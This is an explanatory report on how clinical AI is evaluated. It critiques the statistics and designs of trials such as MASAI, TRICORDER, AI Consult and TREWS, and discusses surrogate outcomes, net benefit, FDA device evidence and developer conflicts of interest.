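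The 12% figure comes from the 82 interval cancers observed with the AI and the 93 observed without it. If the AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless presented "12 per cent fewer interval cancers" as a benefit of AI. ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026) credited its software with contributing to the reduction, and an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called it a clinically relevant improvement.

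Gommers and colleagues were more careful, acknowledging that the study "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, also describes the reduction as nonsignificant. If the true rates were those observed, a new trial would need more than half a million women per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

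News reports also mentioned a 27% fall in interval cancers of aggressive subtypes, from 59 to 43. A simple 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these counts runs from about 0.49 to 1.08, so this result is also compatible with no effect.

Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5% (p = 0.031). In this trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. About two-thirds of the rise came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and the other third from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening round, and others might never have caused symptoms. Later screening rounds could help distinguish these possibilities.

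MASAI provides good evidence that this system can greatly reduce radiologists' reading without a large increase in interval cancers, at least in a programme like this one. Whether a possible increase of up to 18% in these cancers is acceptable depends on how badly the programme needs the radiologists' time. All the readers worked at one hospital in Malmö, most had years of experience, and the trial used one make of mammography machine.

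### The TRICORDER stethoscope trial

TRICORDER tested a stethoscope that records the sound and electrical activity of a patient's heart for 15 seconds. Its AI checks the recording for weak pumping, an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, and valve disease. The trial, funded by public and charitable bodies, randomised 205 British general practices. Clinicians in 96 of them received the stethoscopes and training, while the other 109 continued as usual.

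*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) compared heart failure diagnoses among everyone registered at practices with and without the stethoscope, about 1.55 million people in total. After 12 months, practices with the stethoscope had diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Giving practices the device therefore did not detectably increase heart failure diagnoses, and any increase was probably very small.

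The researchers also ran a per-protocol analysis, which compared patients examined with the device to similar patients at control practices. StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), by the biostatistician Thomas Lumley, sets out how different the results were:

| Diagnosis | Rate among examined patients, relative to similar control patients (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Heart failure | 2.33 (1.28 to 4.26) |
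| Atrial fibrillation | 3.45 (2.24 to 5.32) |
| Valve disease | 1.92 (1.09 to 3.40) |

One reason for the difference is that few patients had the examination, and even a large benefit for a small group can be hard to detect across all patients. Clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations in practices with 701,933 registered patients, or fewer than two per 100. Use also fell over time. The researchers blame extra steps and poor integration with record systems, according to Medcalf's announcement for Imperial College London, *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*.

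The other reason is that clinicians chose whom to examine. A doctor is more likely to listen to the heart of a breathless patient, who is also more likely to have heart failure. The control patients needed only to have had a face-to-face consultation, and their doctors may not have listened to their hearts. The researchers tried to match the groups, but matching on recorded characteristics can miss whatever led the doctor to examine the patient's heart. They could also link only about half of the examined patients to the data they needed.

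Arithmetic suggests that selection explains part of the 2.33. Suppose the examined patients would normally have accounted for 2% of the practices' heart failure diagnoses. Raising their rate to 2.33 times its usual level would increase the practices' total by less than 3%, which could easily go undetected in the trial. But if doctors mostly examined people with worrying symptoms, these patients might have accounted for 10% of diagnoses, and the total would have risen by about 13%, far above the 2% at the upper end of the confidence interval. The device may still help the patients doctors examine with it, but probably by less than the per-protocol figure.

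Average use of the AI-enabled stethoscope was higher than the trial's planners had assumed. They expected at least 60 eligible patients a year per practice, according to the protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025), and practices recorded an average of about 133 examinations each. Low uptake is still a real problem, and Imperial's announcement said it limited the device's impact even though the device "performed well".

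The protocol's sample-size calculation is also hard to follow. It gives 6,000 eligible patients per arm and a heart failure rate of 0.62 per 1,000, which would produce about four diagnoses in each arm. By the standard formula, detecting the planned rise to 0.79 per 1,000 would take about 380,000 patients per arm, before allowing for clustering. The final trial was much more informative than that calculation implies because it counted diagnoses among everyone registered.

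According to StatsChat, the BBC and the Guardian reported the per-protocol results in August 2025, after a conference presentation and months before the full paper appeared. Readers learned that the device doubled heart failure diagnoses before they could learn that practices given it had diagnosed no more cases than practices without it. The *Lancet* paper rightly put the randomised comparison first.

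### Blinding the people who judge outcomes

Clinicians usually know whether they are using AI, but the people who decide whether a patient had a bad outcome often don't need to know. Blinding these assessors matters most when the outcome requires judgment. A doctor who has seen an AI warning of heart failure may record that diagnosis in a borderline case, while a doctor without the AI might wait. The AI group would then have more diagnoses even if its patients were no sicker.

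TRICORDER counted diagnoses in routine medical records. This made a very large trial affordable, but it meant that clinicians who knew their practice's group helped to determine the outcome. A blinded panel could have reviewed a sample of the records to check whether the two groups used the same standard for diagnosis. MASAI's outcomes were less open to such bias because the researchers identified cancers from a regional registry and pathology reports. The women also didn't know their group, so that knowledge could not influence how soon they reported a lump.

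### When to stop a trial early

Researchers sometimes need to stop a trial early because the AI is causing harm, has already shown a clear benefit or has little chance of showing one. They should write the stopping rules before seeing any results. If they check repeatedly and stop at the first p-value below 0.05, they will get too many false positives. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance of a false positive is about 14% when the AI has no effect. Researchers therefore usually require much stronger evidence to stop early for benefit, such as p < 0.001.

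MASAI's safety rule allowed the researchers to halt the trial if the AI group's detection rate was as low as 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. They checked the rate after about 80,000 women had enrolled, three-quarters of the final total. A fall to 3 per 1,000 would have meant about 80 missed cancers among the 40,000 women in the AI group. The team also monitored how often radiologists called women back, which could have given an earlier warning. The lead researcher was the only radiologist who learned the interim results before enrolment ended, so the results could not affect how the others read mammograms.

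TRICORDER's protocol scheduled committee reviews at six and 12 months. The committee could stop the trial for lack of effect at 12 months but not at six, because heart failure takes time to diagnose. Its members were not to know which group was which. They could also order more training if practices averaged fewer than five recordings a month.

### When the software changes during a trial

A trial should normally use one version of the software with fixed settings, as MASAI did. The SPIRIT-AI guidelines for trial protocols call for details of the version and any planned updates. If the developer changes the model halfway through, the overall result will combine both versions and could hide a benefit or harm from one of them.

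The disadvantage is that trials are slow. MASAI's main result appeared almost five years after the first woman enrolled, and two of those years were unavoidable follow-up for interval cancers. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that conventional trials suit AI poorly because a model may be out of date by the time results appear.

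Their concern about old versions is reasonable, but they overstate the damage that changes in medicine do to a trial when they suggest that a new definition of sepsis mid-trial would cause "catastrophic confounding". If both groups switch definitions on the same day, the comparison between them is still fair, although the average result may be harder to interpret. A before-and-after study would not have this protection. Researchers can also apply one definition to all patients when they analyse the data.

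A partial solution is to keep the trial's data and test later versions of the software on them. MASAI's researchers are storing the mammograms so that they can run updated software on them and compare its output with the women's outcomes. This can reveal whether a new version misses cancers that the old one found, but not how radiologists would respond to its marks. It therefore can't replace a trial if the marks change substantially.

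*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes a design called BRIDGE, which reuses earlier trial results for patients on whom the old and new models agree. Suppose an earlier trial had 20,000 patients and the models agree on 18,400 of them. Researchers could reuse those patients' results and recruit only new patients on whom the models disagree. The saving could be large, but the design assumes that the earlier patients would have the same decisions and outcomes if they enrolled today. This assumption is doubtful if treatment has improved or clinicians now trust the AI more.

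Another option is to update the model during the trial. Adaptive trials allow changes that researchers plan in advance, and *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* describes retraining a model partway through. The review warns that unvalidated updates can endanger patients. It would be sensible to test each new version silently first, continue randomising after the switch, and compare each version only with control patients from the same period. Each version then has fewer patients, so researchers may be able to estimate only the average effect of all the versions.

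*Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* goes further and treats a continually updated system as the thing under test. It points to early-stage drug trials, which for more than 30 years have used accumulating results to adjust how they assign patients to treatments. But the treatments themselves stay the same in those trials. A trial of a changing model tests the developer's method of updating it as much as any one version, so a good result offers little reassurance if the developer later changes that method.

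For AI that makes frequent short-term recommendations, researchers could randomise each recommendation, such as by showing or withholding each alert at random. *AI as an intervention* suggests that this method, called micro-randomisation, may be necessary because even adaptive trials may not keep up with improvements in AI. It could quickly show whether a new sepsis alert gets patients antibiotics sooner. It would work poorly for outcomes such as interval cancers, which take years to appear, or when one alert changes how a clinician responds to the next.

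Not every update needs a new trial. *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* recommends that ethical review specify in advance which changes require fresh validation. A faster server probably does not require it if the outputs are identical. A new threshold might need only a silent trial if it barely changes which patients the software flags. A new way of presenting results to clinicians could require another randomised trial, even if the model is the same.

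## Measuring benefit to patients

TRICORDER counted diagnoses of heart failure, and MASAI counted cancers found between screenings. Neither trial was designed to show that patients lived longer or felt better. Those outcomes are often rare or slow to appear, so most researchers count something that happens sooner and more often.

### What a study can count

The outcomes below run from the furthest from patients' health to health itself.

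| What researchers count | Example | Why patients may still be no better off |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A sepsis alert flags 82% of cases | Staff may ignore the alert, or already know |
| Clinicians' decisions | Reviewers judge fewer diagnoses to be wrong | The illness may clear up whatever the diagnosis |
| Time saved | Radiologists do 44% fewer mammogram readings | The hospital may not use the time for patients |
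| Treatment given | More patients with sepsis get antibiotics within an hour | The treatment may not help these patients |
| Patients' health | Fewer patients die or need a hospital bed | Later harms may appear after follow-up ends |

Time saved is the hardest of these benefits to classify, because it helps the hospital directly and patients only through what the hospital does with it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that doctors at Northwestern Medicine who used AI to write notes in more than half of their appointments saw 11.3 more patients a month. That is good for people on a waiting list, but it doesn't show whether these doctors' patients got better care.

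Few researchers measure whether medical AI benefits patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems*, a systematic review of sepsis alerts, found that only three of 11 studies looked at what happened after the alert. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% in the other group.

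### When to trust a surrogate outcome

Every outcome in the table except the last is a surrogate, including antibiotics within an hour. A surrogate is most trustworthy when earlier trials have shown that improving it, by a similar method and in similar patients, also improves health. A correlation between the surrogate and health is not enough. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, but in a trial from the late 1980s, two drugs that suppressed those heartbeats increased deaths.

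For a product that finds disease, the chain from surrogate to health is:

patients helped = extra cases found × share that would have caused harm × share of that harm that treatment prevents

Suppose an AI finds ten extra cases per 1,000 people. If half of those cases would have caused harm and treatment prevents the harm in 40% of them, two people per 1,000 benefit. If only 5% would have caused harm, 0.2 people per 1,000 benefit, although the AI finds the same number of cases.

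A surrogate can also miss harm to people outside the group it measures. The Thai figures cover only patients with sepsis, so if a false alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics to someone without sepsis, any side effects that person suffers won't change the 68%.

### AI-assisted colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, software can analyse the video and mark possible polyps for the doctor to examine. The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, randomised trials have consistently shown that AI raises this rate, particularly by finding very small polyps. Researchers have not followed patients for long enough to know whether this prevents deaths from cancer.

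There is good reason to hope so, because patients of doctors with higher detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after a colonoscopy or to die of it. But a doctor who finds many adenomas without help may also be more careful in other ways, such as cleaning the bowel thoroughly and removing each growth completely. Software that adds tiny adenomas to the count doesn't necessarily make doctors more careful in these ways. Small adenomas are also less likely than large ones to become cancer, so the second term in the chain above may be low.

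The review also reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, most of which are harmless. Removing them adds laboratory costs and worry without preventing cancer. The gain in detection may also be smaller outside trials, since some studies of routine practice have cast doubt on it. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a 2026 commentary, points to large studies, such as ACCEPT, that could show whether better detection reduces cancer and deaths.

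AI may also affect procedures in which doctors don't use it. In the 2025 study of four Polish centres, the detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points after the centres introduced the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that 19 experienced doctors performed the procedures and that the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjusting for recorded differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but the before-and-after design doesn't rule out other causes. The review found no other direct evidence of lost skill.

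If using AI makes doctors worse at detecting adenomas without it, a trial that counts only AI-assisted procedures will overstate the benefit. For example, if AI raised the detection rate by six percentage points when doctors used it and lowered it by six when they didn't, a centre would have to use AI in more than half of its colonoscopies to find more adenomas overall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes a prospective trial of these effects in Norway. The trial measures the share of procedures in which doctors find a polyp of at least 5 mm. Norway's quality registry uses this share as a surrogate for the adenoma detection rate, which is itself a surrogate for cancer.

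### AI Consult in 2025: fewer errors in the notes

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. Penda's AI Consult tool sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o each time the officer completes a section, such as the history or the diagnosis. The tool then shows a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell for advice, or a red pop-up to warn of a serious problem. The officer must acknowledge a red pop-up.

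*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by Penda and OpenAI, with funding from OpenAI. Penda randomly assigned 57 clinicians at 15 clinics to use the tool and 49 to work without it. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. The main comparison ran from 1 March to 18 April 2025, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool.

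A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI. A rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI (95% confidence interval) | Visits with AI per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 |
| Tests ordered | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 |
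| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 |

Two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). Random disagreement usually makes a real difference look smaller, so it can't easily explain these results. A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the AI and 490 without it. A clinician who asked the same questions but wrote down more of the answers would have scored better. The raters also found fewer wrong medicines in the AI group, which suggests that care itself changed, though a fuller note can make a prescription look more justified.

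The improvement also depended on coaching, so the main results measure the combined effect of the AI and coaching. In the first month, diagnostic and treatment errors fell by only 6% and 4%, and either reduction could have been due to chance. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool and showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red warning fell to 20% in their group but stayed at about 40% in the group where the AI ran silently.

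Penda also telephoned patients eight days after their visits. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group (p = 0.234). The published intervals imply that the effect of the AI could range from about 13 fewer such patients per 1,000 to 3 more. About 60% of the outcome data were missing, and Korom and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory.

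The two sets of results are easier to reconcile given how common the errors were. The table implies that raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the AI and 49% with it. If only about 4% of patients were still unwell a week later, most of those whose treatment the raters faulted seem to have recovered anyway. Preventing such an error will usually not change how the patient feels after eight days, but it may prevent rarer or later harm.

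Another of Penda's measures, whether patients sought care elsewhere, could be misleading. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Some patients may have expected an antibiotic and looked for one elsewhere when the clinician rightly refused. If so, counting those visits as failures would penalise good prescribing.

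### AI Consult in 2026: the same tool, with patients' health as the main outcome

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, of AI Consult at 16 Penda clinics. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Research assistants telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group each patient was in. Six Kenyan family doctors, who also did not know the groups, then decided which reported events counted as treatment failures.

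Treatment failures included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned moves to emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems ranging from an inappropriate prescription to death. This measure reflects patients' health much more directly than a rating of the notes, but it counts events of very different importance together.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
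| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admissions and deaths | 14 | 17 |
| Patients lost to follow-up | 61 | 29 |

In a sample of 2,000 visits, the notes again improved with the AI, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan or the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high. But there was no clear change in treatment failures, in the use of antibiotics for fever, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition.

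The panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases and ignored it in 232. Patients may have missed some of the tool's potential benefit because clinicians did not act on good advice.

### How raw and adjusted results can point opposite ways

More patients had treatment failures with the AI than without it, but the trial's main analysis favours the AI. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, where a value below 1 means lower odds of failure with the AI. The main analysis adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, and gave an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

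Such a reversal can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians, and the balance within some clinics was poor. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients were in the AI group and 401 in the other. At Pipeline, the figures were 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
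|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) |

The AI reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with the AI than without it because most patients in the AI group attend the clinic where failures are common. An adjusted analysis that compares patients within each clinic shows the reduction.

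Something like this probably happened in Kenya, since the estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. The statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, though, so the 14 estimates are not independent confirmations. There were also only 196 failures among 103 clinicians, an average of fewer than two each, so the adjustment depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The adjusted result is still the better guide to the AI's effect, but the reversal is a reason to treat it with caution.

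After adjustment, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the AI prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer failures to one more. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. A benefit that large now looks unlikely, but a smaller benefit, no effect and a slight harm are all still possible. The loss of 32 additional patients from the AI group adds some uncertainty, because the groups differed by only eight failures.

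Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, describes "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. The 23% is the fall in the adjusted odds. The AI group had more failures, which a reader would not guess from the report's wording. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says in the report that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

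### Why a quick response to TREWS is not a fair test

A study can measure mortality without showing whether an AI affected it. TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), developed at Johns Hopkins University, alerts staff to possible sepsis. Researchers studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. They compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group whose alerts were confirmed within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

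TREWS had flagged everyone in both groups, so the study compares quick responses with slow ones, not patients with and without TREWS. Clinicians decided which alerts to confirm quickly, and they may have found this easier for patients with obvious infections that respond well to treatment. Patients with several illnesses are harder to diagnose and more likely to die. A well-staffed ward may also answer alerts sooner and give better care in general.

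Suppose a quick response has no effect on mortality. Patients with clear symptoms have a 10% risk of death, and those with confusing symptoms have a 20% risk. If 80% of the quick group have clear symptoms but only 40% of the slow group do, mortality will be 12% in the quick group and 16% in the slow group. This 25% relative reduction is entirely due to the larger share of patients with clear symptoms in the quick group.

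The researchers adjusted for patients' severity and symptoms, which should remove part of this bias. But records may not show why a doctor hesitated. Bias could also make the benefit look smaller than it is, if clinicians responded first to the patients who looked closest to death. The true effect of a quick response could be smaller or larger than 18.7%. A fairer test would randomly show or hide the alerts and compare all the patients in each group, regardless of how quickly clinicians responded.

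Others often drop this distinction when they cite the result. Mirugwe calls the study a "trial" that showed reduced sepsis mortality. Stanford HAI lists an 18.7% reduction among the reported outcomes of TREWS at 13 Cleveland Clinic hospitals, although the five-hospital comparison of quick and slow responses gave the same figure.

### Net benefit

If a hospital can't measure patients' health directly, it can at least weigh an AI's correct alarms against its false ones. Net benefit does this in one number:

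net benefit = (true positives ÷ patients) − (false positives ÷ patients) × [risk threshold ÷ (1 − risk threshold)]

The risk threshold is the lowest risk at which a clinician would treat the patient. A threshold of 10% implies that treating nine healthy patients is as bad as failing to treat one ill patient, so each false positive counts for a ninth of a true positive.

Suppose an AI tests 1,000 patients and produces 90 true positives and 90 false positives. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is 90/1,000 − (90/1,000 × 0.1/0.9) = 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. That is the same net benefit as finding 80 ill patients per 1,000 with no false positives.

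The result is useful only in comparison with the alternatives. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of 0. If 100 of the 1,000 patients are ill, treating everyone produces 100 true positives and 900 false ones. With the AI's flags unchanged, the comparison depends on the threshold:

| Risk threshold | Follow the AI | Treat everyone | Treat nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.089 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.080 | 0 | 0 |
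| 50% | 0 | −0.800 | 0 |

At 1%, the treatment is so harmless that giving it to everyone is slightly better than using the AI. At 50%, the treatment is so risky that the harm from false alarms cancels out the AI's benefit. The AI is useful between those extremes, even though its accuracy is the same in every row.

The same reasoning applies to Mass General Brigham's choice of alert threshold for the newer Epic sepsis model. The lower threshold caught 66 more cases but caused 1,180 more false alarms, so it has the higher net benefit only if clinicians would act on a sepsis risk of about 5% or less.

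Net benefit estimates how much patients would gain if clinicians acted on every alarm and treatment worked as well as the threshold implies. It does not measure what happened to patients, so the calculated value would still be 0.08 if staff ignored the alarms and patients gained nothing.

### Patients per success, false alarms and cost

The number needed to treat is the number of patients who must receive an intervention for one more to benefit. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk. If AI Consult prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, clinicians must use it for 200 patients to prevent one failure. At the favourable end of the trial's range, the number is 77. At the other end, the tool causes one extra failure per 1,000 patients.

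A number needed to treat means little unless the outcome is stated with it. Korom and colleagues report a number needed to treat of 18.1 for AI Consult, but the outcome is diagnostic errors in the notes. A reader who took the outcome to be patients helped would think the tool about 11 times as effective as the later trial's estimate suggests.

False alarms take up staff time even when nobody acts on them. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in two years of data from five hospitals. Staff evaluated 89% of them and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. They therefore evaluated about 17,400 alerts without confirming sepsis, or nearly five a day at each hospital. This is a modest burden for a large hospital, but staff can lose patience with a less accurate system. Mirugwe reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the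 Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023.

In the 2026 trial, AI Consult cost about four cents per patient in OpenAI fees. In an unplanned analysis, Agweyu and colleagues also found that antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower per patient with the AI. On these figures, the savings exceed the fees for GPT-4o. If the tool prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, as estimated, preventing each one would cost about $8 in fees.

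But the fees are probably a small part of the total cost, which also includes engineering, coaching and clinicians' time. In the 2025 study, clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with the AI and 13.0 without it. An extra 3.4 minutes per visit would add up to about 23,000 hours a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. The later trial recorded a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time may shrink as clinicians get used to the tool, or the two studies may have measured visit time differently.

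### How many authorised devices have evidence of benefit

In August 2026, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, published a census of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025:

| | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| With results posted on the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
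| With a peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| With patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centred outcomes, which included death, serious illness, daily functioning and quality of life, counted only if they were the trial's primary outcome. Of the 34 trials, 28 mainly measured accuracy or another surrogate outcome. Nine had fewer than 100 participants.

The method does not fully support the claim in the paper's title. The researchers looked for registered trials by using software to collect trial numbers from the FDA's online summaries of 510(k) devices. These summaries describe the evidence companies submitted before authorisation, so this search will usually miss trials that began later or that universities ran independently. Some summaries were unavailable, and others may describe a trial without giving its number. The researchers also searched PubMed, a database of medical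 papers, for device names alongside words such as "mortality", but a paper may not use the device's commercial name.

The radiology results suggest that the census missed many trials. It linked only three of 1,059 radiology devices to a registered trial, while Stanford HAI counted 536 papers in 2025 alone that reported prospective trials of AI for medical imaging. Many of those papers must concern models that the FDA has not authorised, but the gap is very large. The census also overcounts prospective trials, since it describes the 34 trials as prospective but classifies four of them as retrospective.

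The broader conclusion probably still holds. Even if the census found only one in ten of the devices with patient-centred trials, the true number would be 30, or about 2% of the total. Another analysis, cited by Stanford HAI, covered 1,016 authorisations up to December 2024 and found randomised trial data for only 2.4% of the devices that had clinical studies. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not examine other medical devices, so their figures can't show whether AI is unusual in this respect.

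An analysis by Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 6% of 950 authorised AI devices had been recalled, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. The reasons for recall range from minor software corrections to dangerous faults, so this figure does not measure how often devices harm patients. The absence of a recall also does not show that a device helps patients, because a device can work exactly as designed and make no difference to them.

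### Whether low-risk tools need outcome trials

Not all of the 1,357 devices need a trial that counts deaths or hospital admissions. If software measures kidney volume as accurately as a radiologist, and the radiologist checks the result, patients should do as well as before. A trial would be an expensive way to confirm what the accuracy study already implies. The same argument applies, a little less strongly, when a product detects a disease that doctors already know how to treat. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort the devices by risk, autonomy or how closely doctors supervise them, so the census can't show how many devices need a trial but lack one.

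Another objection to outcome trials is that they need many patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose compulsory outcome trials of at least 2,000 patients after a device is cleared. If 2% of patients have a bad outcome, a trial with 1,000 in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 0.6%, a 70% reduction. Few diagnostic products could achieve that, so many trials of this size would be inconclusive even if the product worked.

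The case for exempting low-risk tools is weakest when a tool influences treatment for very large numbers of people. Clinicians can overrule AI Consult, and Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the tool was outside its remit. But if Penda used it for all 400,000 of its annual visits, the range from the 2026 trial would mean between 5,200 fewer and 400 more treatment failures a year. A health service that already plans to introduce such a tool can narrow that range fairly cheaply by randomly choosing which clinics get it first and using routine records to compare hospital admissions and deaths.

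## Bias when the developer's partners run the test

Many of the studies described so far had close ties to the product's developer. IDx paid for the pivotal trial of IDx-DR, Google staff co-wrote the AMIE study, and OpenAI funded and co-wrote the 2025 study of AI Consult. Every test involves many small decisions, such as which patients to leave out and how to settle a borderline diagnosis. People who want the product to succeed may unintentionally make those decisions in its favour, although their involvement does not by itself make a result wrong.

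### What ties a hospital to a developer

American academic medical centres, which are hospitals affiliated with medical schools, used to buy most of their AI as finished products. Athni (2026), in *Academic Medical Centers Partner with Industry for Co-Development of Clinical AI*, reports that leading centres increasingly develop products jointly with technology companies. The hospital contributes patient data without identifying details, clinicians' expertise and a place to test the product, while the company provides models, computing and engineers. Mass General Brigham, for example, has a ten-year agreement with GE HealthCare to develop AI for CT and MRI scans.

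A company may pay the hospital for research or pay its doctors consulting fees. The hospital may also own shares in the company or earn income from licensing its data and inventions. One partnership can combine several of these ties. In 2018 ProPublica reported on Paige.AI, a start-up developing software to diagnose cancer from tissue slides. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center received about 9% of the company in exchange for use of its archive of 25 million slides. The deal was exclusive, except for slides from federally funded research. The company's founders included the chairman of the hospital's pathology department, the head of one of its laboratories and a member of its board, all of whom held shares. Three other board members had invested. The hospital had not sought an independent valuation of the archive or invited competing bids.

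Memorial Sloan Kettering responded that independent members of its board and management had vetted the arrangement, and that nobody with an interest in the company could take part in the hospital's decisions about it. The department chairman said he would give up his shares. But the hospital also said that staff who invented the licensed technology can share in the proceeds and that the pathology department would receive research funding. Keeping investors out of negotiations does little to prevent bias when a pathologist in that department has to decide whether a borderline slide shows cancer, if the decision will count for or against the software. Paige was still years from selling a product, so its case illustrates these ties rather than a biased result.

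Other ties involve no payment. A doctor who has spent two years helping design a product will usually hope it works. Researchers with early access to a new model may worry about losing that access if they publish a critical paper. Shared authorship gives hospital staff and the developer's employees a common interest in a striking result.

American companies must report their payments to clinicians in a public database called Open Payments. *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Bergman, Patel and Shah, 2025) found $59.3 million in payments related to AI devices to 46,315 clinicians between 2017 and 2023. The annual total rose from $5.3 million to $14.5 million. Most payments were small, and about 97% of the recipients received food or drink. In diagnostic radiology, the median payment was $48 but the average was $517, so a few large payments made up much of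 the total.

These figures leave out research payments, which can fund validation studies. They include payments for hardware, such as imaging systems for surgeons, so they do not measure ties in diagnostic AI alone. Teaching hospitals were 34% more likely than other hospitals to have a clinician who had received a payment. Hospitals with at least 400 beds were 76% more likely to have one than those with fewer than 100, no doubt partly because they have more clinicians. Since developers often seek partners among large teaching hospitals, some of the clinicians who test AI will have received money from companies that sell it. Bergman and colleagues did not examine whether the payments affected any test results.

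### How common ties are in published tests

*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found 131 published studies of commercial products that analyse eye images. Only 50 were independent of the manufacturer (the abstract gives 49). Of the other 81, 80 had an author affiliated with the manufacturer, 14 had its direct funding, and 13 had both. A reader who checked only who paid for each study would have noticed the manufacturer's involvement in 14 of the 81. The count of 50 may also be too high, because a study by a hospital that owned shares in the manufacturer could still qualify as independent.

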